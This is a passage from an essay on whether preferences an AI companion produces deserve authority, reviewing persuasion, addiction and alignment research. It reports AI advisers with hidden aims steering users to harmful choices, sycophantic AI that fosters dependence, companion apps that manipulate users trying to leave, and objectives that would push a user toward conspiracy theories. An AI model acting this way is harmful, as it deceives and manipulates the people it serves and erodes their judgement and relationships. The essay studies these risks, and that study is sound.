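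Maya's old opinion may also weaken before she has a new one. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people discussed issues including housing and immigration with an AI that tried to either strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of making them more confident. By spring, Maya might simply be less sure that her town should stay small. That could be a healthy response to arguments she hadn't considered, or it could leave her easier to persuade in the summer.

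### Advisers with hidden aims

Someone can change her opinion about basic income without acting differently. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices rather than opinions in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems about either shopping, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

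All the advisers ran on GPT-4o, but their instructions differed. A neutral adviser was told to help the user. A second had a secret target, which was to get the user to favour one particular harmful option. It would earn 100 points for doing so, 50 if the user favoured another harmful option and none if the user favoured the good one. A third had the same target and a list of established psychological tactics.

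| Adviser | Changed to a harmful option, shopping | Changed to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(These shopping figures come from the paper's results. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim, but the effect sizes that the paper reports fit the figures in the table.)

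People sometimes changed to a harmful option even with the neutral adviser. The hidden aim made such changes more common by about 33 percentage points in shopping and 30 in the emotional problems. The list of tactics made little difference, so giving a capable model a goal that conflicts with the user's interests might be enough to make a companion manipulative, even if the company never teaches it to manipulate anyone.

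The choices were hypothetical, however, so nobody spent money or risked a friendship. The products also had no brand names, which left participants little to rely on except a short description and the adviser. Someone choosing how to treat a friend of ten years would know much more. The experiment is also better evidence about means than about ends. The shoppers had to find a suitable tracker within a budget, and the adviser misled them about which one that was. This is worrying for anyone who takes advice from an AI, but it isn't a change in what people want for its own sake.

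### Whether people notice or mind

Most of the shoppers didn't seem to notice the adviser's hidden aim. When Sabour and colleagues asked for general impressions, 13% of those with the hidden-aim adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose adviser also had tactics. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10% of either group did. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. In the emotional problems, 86% of people found the hidden-aim adviser helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral one.

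Users whose assistant quietly made arguments about basic income rated it as slightly more biased, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and were a little less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it as much as other users did. Velez and colleagues think this gives companies a commercial reason not to try to change their users' political views.

Companies, by contrast, have a commercial incentive to make AI flattering. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on sycophantic AI, which flatters its users or sides with them too readily. After discussing a conflict with it, people were less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. One possible reason they were less willing to make amends is that the flattering AI mentioned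 the other person and their point of view less often. If Maya told a companion like this about a quarrel over a missed Thursday dinner, she might be less inclined to ring her friend and more inclined to talk to the companion.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took part in Sharma, McCain and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than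 1% of those on software.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and some may want an AI to decide for them. Still, a company that trained its companion on these ratings could reward it for weakening its users' judgement. Some users did later regret sending messages that the AI had written for them, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

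### From opinions to final values

Maya's question is mostly about final values, but these experiments mostly measured whether people agreed with a policy, how confident they were, how much of £1 they would give away, or which of four options they preferred. Someone who came to support basic income might have changed only her beliefs about its effects. Researchers could check this by correcting any false claims and seeing whether she still supported it.

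There is less evidence about values themselves. The closest result is probably the two-week change in moral judgements described earlier. Two weeks is long enough to rule out a passing mood, but the results for political opinions show how much of a change can fade between the first month and the tenth. The survey of Character.AI users covered about a year, but it was mainly about well-being, and participants chose how much to use the service.

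Sharma and colleagues found no signs that AI had actually distorted users' value judgements, as opposed to having the potential to. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They warn that finding no signs of distorted values doesn't show that there were none. Their method would be especially likely to miss a change like Maya's, because it examined single conversations and relied on signs such as a user expressing regret. If Maya had come to prefer the companion to her friends and was glad of it, she would have no reason to express regret.

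A better study would randomly offer some people an AI companion for a year. It would ask everyone what they cared about, and what they would give up for it, before the year began, when it ended and several months later. It would also need companions with different leanings. This would be expensive but not unrealistic, since 2,566 of the 3,160 people in the basic-income experiment took part in the final survey.

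Until someone runs a study like that, Maya should probably be less sure of her forecast, especially the part about strangers. She expects to go from 30% to 80% confidence that strangers have an equal claim on her. The most persuasive combinations in the 2025 experiments raised agreement with a policy by an estimated 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, measured immediately after the conversation. Agreement with a policy isn't the same as confidence in a moral claim, but the comparison is still useful. A lasting move of 50 points would require the effects of many conversations to build up, and nobody in these experiments had more than one open conversation a week about the same question for months. Her change of mind about housing is easier to believe because it depends partly on factual claims, which AI is good at supplying.

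## When the later preference comes from addiction or dependence

Maya might come to prefer the companion to her friends just by using it every evening, without anyone persuading her. If she couldn't leave it alone by the end of the year, most people would think her wish for its company was poor evidence that the company was good for her, as they would with a smoker's wish for a cigarette. But experience also strengthens harmless preferences, such as the music student's love of quartets, so it isn't obvious why a preference should lose authority because past use has strengthened it.

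### The case that addiction can be rational

The boldest defence of addictive preferences comes from economics. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions are usually rational. On their model, the addict has stable preferences, foresees what using will do to her, and follows the plan that is best for her overall. Only her stock of past consumption changes. In discrete steps,

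S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + c(t).

S(t) is the stock in period t, c(t) is how much she uses in that period, and d is the share of the stock that wears off. The larger the stock, the more she gains by using again rather than abstaining. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted to a thing if using more of it now leads her to use more later. This definition covers jogging, religion and music as well as heroin. An addiction is harmful if the stock lowers her utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them.

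In an invented example, Owen and Ines are each offered an AI companion for three months and must start in the first month or not at all. Half the stock, S, wears off each month, and a month of use adds 1 to it. Using the companion brings a benefit of v + 2S that month, and the stock does harm of 4S whether they use the companion or not. Owen's wife has recently died and his evenings are empty, so v is 3 for him. Ines has plenty of people to see, so v is 1 for her. If they never start, each month is worth 0. The table shows what each month is worth to someone who has used the companion in every earlier month.

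| Month | Stock | Owen, if he uses it | Owen, if he stops | Ines, if she uses it | Ines, if she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −6 | −2 | −6 |

Owen's total is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, so he should start. Ines's is 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, so she should decline. Skipping a month or quitting early would lower either total.

Owen gets less out of the companion every month, but the benefit of continuing rather than stopping grows from 3 points to 5 and then 6. Somebody who met him in the third month might think he was trapped, although he foresaw all of it and was still better off for having started. But Ines would also feel a growing desire to continue, and by the third month she would be 4 points better off continuing than stopping, even though she should never have started. So even on the theory most favorable to addicts, a strong later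 wish to continue doesn't show that starting was worthwhile.

How much a person cares about the future also matters. Ines would start if she gave each month less than half the weight of the month before. Becker and Murphy would still consider her rational, because they use what they call a weak concept of rationality, which lets people discount the future as heavily as they like. They answer the objection that real addicts are often miserable by arguing that many people become addicted because an event such as a death or a divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the thing they are addicted to. Their reply fits Owen well.

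Some evidence suggests that addicts look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that Americans were smoking 34% fewer cigarettes per head eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers. They also predict that people will smoke less now if they expect cigarettes to cost more later. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* calls the earlier evidence for this "very fragile", but finds better evidence in cigarette taxes. Smoking fell after legislators passed the taxes but before the price rose. That counts against the idea that smokers ignore the future, but someone can look ahead, make a sensible plan and then fail to follow it.

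### Wanting what isn't good for you

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that addicts often have no consistent plan, because people discount rewards very steeply over short delays. In a simple version, a reward of A that is D days away has a present value of A / (1 + D). Suppose Thursday evening with the companion is worth 5 to Maya, and dinner with her friends that evening is worth 8, but she feels the benefit of the dinner only on Friday. Ten days earlier, she values the companion at 5/11 ≈ 0.45 and the dinner at 8/12 ≈ 0.67, so she plans to go. On Thursday evening the companion is worth 5 and the dinner 8/2 = 4, so she stays in. If rewards lost the same proportion of their value with each day of delay, her ranking would never reverse.

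On this account, Maya can predict that she will want to stay in on Thursday without learning any reason to stay in. The preference appears because the companion is close at hand, and by Friday she may wish she had gone out. The account explains a series of missed dinners better than it explains a settled change in what she prefers. If she still preferred the companion on a Monday, when she was planning the week after next, its closeness couldn't be the reason.

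The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2004 that much addictive use is a mistake. In their model, past use makes a person sensitive to cues, such as the smell of smoke. Normally she chooses what she prefers, but a cue can put her in a "hot" state in which she uses the drug regardless of what she prefers. She may know this about herself and avoid places where people smoke. If a notification similarly made Maya open the app before she had considered whether she wanted to, her forecast that she would open it would be a forecast of errors, with no more authority than a forecast that she would sometimes dial the wrong number.

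The theory of rational addiction can accommodate cues. Yang and Zhang (2014), in *Rational Addictive Behavior under Uncertainty*, add them to Becker and Murphy's model as random events, along with sobering episodes that discourage use, and still derive an optimal plan. So showing that a cue came before the use doesn't show that the use was irrational. The smell of bread, for example, can make someone realise that she is hungry and would enjoy some. Bernheim and Rangel also need to claim that the cue makes the addict act without regard to how much she would gain.

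In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish wanting a thing from liking it. They describe rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain regions that drive the pursuit of rewards. The rats never went after food, but when researchers put something sweet in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more but show no more signs of liking it. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes this system more reactive to drug cues in vulnerable people, sometimes for years, even if they like the drug no more than before.

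The quotation marks distinguish this kind of "wanting" from wanting in the everyday sense. As *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, it can be unconscious and needn't involve any goal. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users kept choosing a button that delivered a dose too low to feel over another button, while insisting that both were worthless. If Maya estimated her later utility from how often she expected to open the app, she might write down 100 for a life that she would pursue intensely but enjoy at about 10.

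Both theories can explain why Owen's enjoyment fell while his pull towards the companion grew, but they differ about what happens after someone stops. On Becker and Murphy's account, Owen keeps going because stopping would hurt, and the hurt should shrink as his stock wears off. Robinson and Berridge point out that people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended, some without expecting to enjoy the drug much. Becker and Murphy could attribute a relapse to new stress, but that explanation works less well for someone who relapses on a good day because she passed her old dealer's house.

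Most of this evidence concerns drugs, and most people who try even those drugs don't become addicted. For heroin, Robinson and Berridge put the share who do at 25–40%. It is not known whether a friendly chatbot could sensitise anyone's brain in the same way.

### The willing addict

Perhaps the trouble with an addict's preference is only that he doesn't endorse it. That is true of Frankfurt's addict who wants not to want the drug. Frankfurt calls him unwilling, because he takes it against his own will. A Reddit user whom *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) quotes was in a similar conflict. This person had become deeply attached to an AI chat app, decided to uninstall it, and wrote, "I feel broken because of it." (Unlike Frankfurt's addict, the user did manage to stop.)

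Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who has the same craving and can't resist it either, but is delighted to have it. If the craving weakened, he would try to restore it. Frankfurt thinks that this man takes the drug of his own free will and may be responsible for taking it. His will still isn't free, because the craving would make him take the drug whether or not he wanted it to. But as with Beth, who acquired Manson's values, his responsibility for acting on the desire wouldn't show that he had any reason to acquire it.

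The willing addict's approval may just be a way of coping, like the clown's gratitude for his broken legs. But approval can also be well founded. A dying patient may depend on morphine, know it, and be glad to have it. She and the willing addict both endorse a desire they can't control, but they differ in what the drug does for them.

Disapproving of a desire doesn't show that one should give it up either. A man whose parents taught him that music was sinful might be ashamed that he can't keep away from the piano. He is unwilling in Frankfurt's sense, but he would probably do better to give up the shame than the piano. Maya expects to be contented with her life with the companion, so if she turned out to be addicted at all, she would be more like the willing addict than the unwilling one.

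### Glasses, spouses and habits

Becker and Murphy include "other people" among the things to which someone can be addicted, so a happy marriage could count as an addiction under their definition. The everyday meaning of "addiction" is narrower, and it is the one relevant to a preference's authority.

Someone who relies on her glasses would be nearly helpless without them, but wearing them doesn't make her want to wear them for longer and longer. They help her do things she already wants to do, and she would happily throw them away if surgery corrected her sight. A habit is different from reliance. If Maya opened the app with her morning coffee out of habit, she might do it without thinking, but she could give it up with only mild irritation if she had a reason to.

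Depending on a spouse usually involves attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, lists the four signs psychologists look for: wanting to be near someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feeling distress when separated. A good marriage has all four, and the secure base makes it easier to have a life outside the marriage.

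Addiction, by contrast, involves losing control, letting use crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite serious harm. So how much a person would miss something is a poor test of addiction. A better test is whether her use still responds to her reasons, so that she would cut down if she thought it was doing her too much harm. A marriage can also fail this test, as when someone keeps going back to a violent partner she has decided to leave.

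Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found that researchers frequently treated "dependence", "addiction" and "over-reliance" as synonyms. They sorted the studies into work on compulsive use, on letting AI do one's thinking, and on emotional dependence. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* warns against automatically reading a high score on its dependence scale as addiction or harm. The problem of a student who can't write an essay without AI may have little in common with that of someone who can't stop talking to an AI companion.

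Researchers disagree about whether anyone is addicted to AI in the strict sense. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, think a behavioural-addiction framework fits heavy chatbot use. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) draws on discussions in 14 Reddit communities and describes people hooked on escapist role play, artificial companionship, or asking one question after another. But Dolan reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and others reviewed 12 studies and concluded that the studies demonstrated neither addiction nor true attachment.

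Withdrawal is hard to tell from grief, so apparent signs of it don't settle whether a preference comes from addiction. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, users felt grief, anger and loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, but accepts that they may not amount to a diagnosis. People feel the same emotions when a spouse dies, and we don't treat those emotions as evidence of addiction.

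### Weeks with a chatbot

A social media experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offers an earlier benchmark. People who could limit their own future screen time used their phones substantially less, which suggests that they had been using them more than they wanted to. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That leaves more than two-thirds unexplained by poor self-control, so heavy use alone doesn't show that someone is addicted. They also found that people pay little attention to how their current use will form future habits. This finding conflicts with Becker and Murphy's model, in which addicts take full account of that effect.

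*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest early trials of AI use, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though the heaviest user averaged almost 28. At the end of the month, people who had used it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than people who had used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

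That doesn't show that the extra minutes caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk, and people whose month was going badly may have talked more. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season could have caused the drop. The evidence on topics is firmer because they were assigned at random, and it suggests that loneliness and dependence don't always rise together. For a given amount of use, people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot.

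Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested directly whether wanting and liking diverge. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, both because people had tired of the warm versions and because they had come to like the cold ones more.

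Their attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with relationship-seeking AI were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the difference grew over the month. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future, by nearly 6 points more than the other group. Yet they felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and the warmer versions had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

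Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. But about 41% of participants liked the AI less over time and about 68% wanted it more. If the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% (0.41 × 0.68) would have shown both, which is more than the 23% who did. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, and one more for every 11 when the relationship-seeking AI also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

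"Wanting" here meant sadness at the end of a conversation, which is closer to attachment than to the pull Robinson and Berridge describe. People are sad at the end of a holiday without craving another. Much of the increase also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The most relationship-seeking version of the AI produced less attachment than a moderate one, whereas larger doses of a drug usually create more dependence. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement, in which AI takes time from healthier activities, may describe their results better than addiction.

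A trial supports that suggestion. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group's mood didn't detectably improve, and its members worked about as long as the others did.

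For 84% of the trial's participants, the most frequent use of AI was productivity rather than companionship. Some said that without AI they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. An assistant can apparently reduce people's contact with others even when they don't crave the assistant or notice the change. But the trial is weak evidence about how hard it is to stop using AI, because it admitted only people willing to abstain for $40 a week.

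Other studies have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting every day with a randomly chosen human peer helped more, though the peers had met briefly beforehand. A companion designed for wellness improved college students' well-being over six weeks. Someone in Owen's position might therefore benefit a good deal, at least for a while, particularly if they have no stranger or peer to talk to.

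### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companies can also design an AI companion to keep people talking after they have decided to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps. It chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times in each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

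The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read similar exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
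|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement, but the largest increase in time was about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and the other replies did so partly by making them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a follow-up experiment, people who received the hint expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who received a neutral goodbye. The hint also kept people longest without making them more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that tracked only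 usage and cancellations would have good reason to adopt it.

Staying for another minute and a half isn't addiction, and three-quarters of the people whose later messages the researchers examined repeated that they were leaving. But if Becker and Murphy are right that use builds on itself, small delays matter, because each one adds to c(t) without Maya having planned it, and she begins the next evening with a slightly larger stock. Becker and Murphy's defence of the addict depended on the addict having foreseen and accepted that stock.

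### What Maya should make of her forecast

Maya is more like Ines than Owen, so she has less loneliness for an AI companion to relieve and more contact with other people for it to displace. A lonelier person could reasonably sign up on the same evidence.

"I will prefer the companion" could also describe different futures. Maya might enjoy it as much in December as in January, go without it for a week when she had a reason to, and still turn up on Thursdays. As far as addiction is concerned, her preference would then be no more suspect than a liking for a new friend. Or she might enjoy it less each month and keep opening it anyway. She should then count the foreseen preference against signing up, as she would a foreseen illness, and give it more weight the stronger it was likely to be.

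The evidence gives her little reason to expect the worst. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey in *Living with AI Companions*, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Displacement seems the more likely danger, and it can happen without craving. She might skip a few dinners with friends because the companion was easier, find the next one a little awkward, and skip more. By the end of the year she could sincerely and calmly prefer the companion, with her self-control intact, because her friendships had got worse. When she talks to people who have spent a year with a companion, she could ask whether they still enjoyed it towards the end, how long they missed it after stopping, and how often they had seen their friends that autumn.

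## What an AI should aim at when it can change its user

The company that trains Maya's companion faces a version of her problem, because it has to decide what counts as serving her well. "Give her what she wants" is an incomplete instruction when the companion's replies help determine what she will want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine what follows from different ways of completing that instruction.

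### Putting the user's preferences inside the model

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the state changes (partly by chance), and a reward function gives the step a score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over some number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function represents what the user wants, and it never changes.

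Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their model the user has a cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function. The rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′ when the AI takes action a. An action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. Sometimes one policy is best by every reward function the user could come to have, and then the designers can simply choose it. Otherwise they have to decide which of her reward functions should count.

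In the paper's main example, Bob naturally dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and −100.

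Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as it occurs. If it shows him the content at all H steps, it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step:

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Doing nothing scores 10H over a horizon of H steps. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing the content scores 0, but over three, doing nothing scores 30 and showing the content scores 100. The system will therefore convert Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, even though nobody designed it to spread conspiracy theories. The three-step totals depend on whether Bob's preferences before or after his conversion are used to score the outcomes.

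| Who scores the three steps | Always show the content | Never show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

One could reply that if the scores are right, Bob is better off converted. Pettigrew's weighted average can lead to a similar conclusion when the later preference is strong enough. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding the scores assumes that one self's 100 means the same as another's, an assumption philosophers dispute. They also consider whether the natural Bob should have given a much lower score if he minded so much. But then the converted Bob could raise his own score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop changing his score.

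The result also holds without extreme numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove it for simple cases in which the AI can change the user once, permanently. If the user's average satisfaction per step could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, changing her is the best policy over a long enough horizon. Suppose Maya would score each month of her old life at 7. With the companion, she would score the first three months at 4, while she still missed her friends, and every later month at 8. Compared with her old life, she would lose 9 points in the first three months and then gain 1 a month, so she would break even after a year. A company that maximised her satisfaction over two years would therefore have a reason to change her.

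Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but a system that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait, which pleases a user now but makes her trust later recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem.

### Eight objectives and their flaws

Since no choice of horizon solves the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system.

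| Objective | What the AI tries to satisfy | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's preferences at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final | The preferences she has at the end | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial | The preferences she has at the start | Can lock them in, or make her miserable in their service |
| Natural-shift | The preferences she would have had at each moment without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on those, and can still push her into a life she comes to hate |
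| Constrained | Her preferences at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | Her preferences at the next step only | Makes the AI less capable and still favours clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change her for the worse |
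| Improvement by every self's lights | Every set of preferences she could come to have, none of which may rate the AI as worse than nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Recommender systems that count clicks as they happen come close to the real-time objective. Developers often train chatbots by asking people to compare replies they have already read, which is closer to the final objective. This may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since people rate a reply highly if it wins them over, whether or not it deserves the rating.

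Serving only the initial preferences can go wrong, although it looks safe and is roughly what someone who stands by her present values might ask for. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then come to hate the life and score each step of it at −10. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he came to dislike it. It would also change his preferences while trying only to satisfy his initial ones.

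A defender of present values could say that Derek asked for this. Parfit's young Russian made a similar request, but the peasants would benefit from his land whatever he later felt. Derek's ambition concerns only his own life, and nobody else gains if he is unhappy in it.

The same objective can also prevent people from changing their minds. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy content. If he lost interest on his own, it would try to renew his interest. Updating the record by asking him again every few months might not help, because if the system had kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more conspiracy content.

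The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits a policy only if every self the user could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then rules out any permitted policy if another would be better for one self and worse for none. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies.

For Maya, the rule could forbid a companion that reminded her about her Thursday dinners. She would welcome the reminders tonight, but a later self who preferred to stay in might rate them worse than having no companion. The rule therefore gives a veto to a self who might exist only if the companion had behaved badly. That makes the rule very safe, but it would prevent a lot of help that Maya now wants.

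### The same numbers, a different verdict

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even on days when she will be too tired to want it. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same numbers as Bob's, but many people who think converting Bob is wrong would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana.

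If they are right, no objective that depends only on those numbers can give the correct answer in both cases. This seems to me a deeper problem than any flaw in the table, because a ninth objective of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

A designer could add more information, such as whether Diana hired the trainer for this purpose. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description leaves things out, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about how one's preferences change, and Bob and Diana may differ in that preference.

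Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either invites unwanted influence or forbids too much, and that there may be no definitive answer. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Maya's friends do this, but an AI, unlike them, may have been trained on millions of conversations to raise its ratings.

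### Limiting the change itself

Kanwal and Tran respond by restricting how an AI may change people. Their system would try to improve a person's actual well-being, as best it could estimate it, within limits they call meta-preferences. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that at the end of some period, the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her preferences at that time, stay below a set level.

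On its own, this requirement has the same problem as the final objective. The converted Bob would be perfectly satisfied, and so would Harman's Deborah, who would be glad of her child whether or not she should have waited. The requirement is easier to defend as a limit than as a goal, because it rules out changes that people end up rejecting without implying that every change they accept is fine. But a system under this limit would still have a reason to make people easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran mention judging over a longer period instead of at a single date, which would help only if the period included some time before the change.

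Kanwal and Tran therefore have to rely heavily on their other limits. One is that the AI must not act in ways expected to make the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences less accurate. That would protect Bob from false conspiracy theories. It wouldn't cover Maya's view of what she owes to strangers, because Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements. It also wouldn't cover her liking for the companion's company, which needn't rest on a false belief. They also want an AI to avoid increasing conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values. But a companion could reduce Maya's conflict over Thursdays by weakening her attachment to her friends.

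The most relevant limit for her is on influence. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person would be expected to have with the AI to those she would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They cap the gap at each moment and also the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose Maya's attachment to her friends would stay at 100 without the companion and fall by five points a month with it. If the cap were 20, the companion would reach it after four months. Gandhi's limit moved each time he took a pill, but this one would stay where it was, because it doesn't depend on what Maya has come to find acceptable. (Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline.)

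But the limit treats good and bad changes alike. If an AI tutor taught a student to love quartets, the gap would count against the tutor every month that she went on loving them. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor, which could remove the gap. The baseline for a companion is harder to choose. A companion might change Maya a great deal compared with a year of solitary evenings, but hardly at all compared with a year of talking to a persuasive new friend. Kanwal and Tran also admit that comparing with no intervention works badly when someone's present course is harmful, as in addiction. An AI that helped a heavy drinker stop would be right to change his preferences a lot.

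### Good roles and honest mistakes

Another response is to stop treating preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an AI should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. This offers a way to distinguish Bob from Diana, because getting a reluctant client to exercise is part of a trainer's job, while turning viewers into conspiracy theorists is not part of a recommender's. A tutor may likewise change what a pupil values, within limits that parents and teachers have long argued over.

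An AI companion has no such settled role. It is partly a friend, partly an adviser and partly a product, and the standards for these conflict. A friend may ask Maya to stay a little longer, but an adviser who earned money from every extra hour shouldn't. People would have to negotiate standards for the new role, and those consulted might include regular users whose preferences the companions had already changed.

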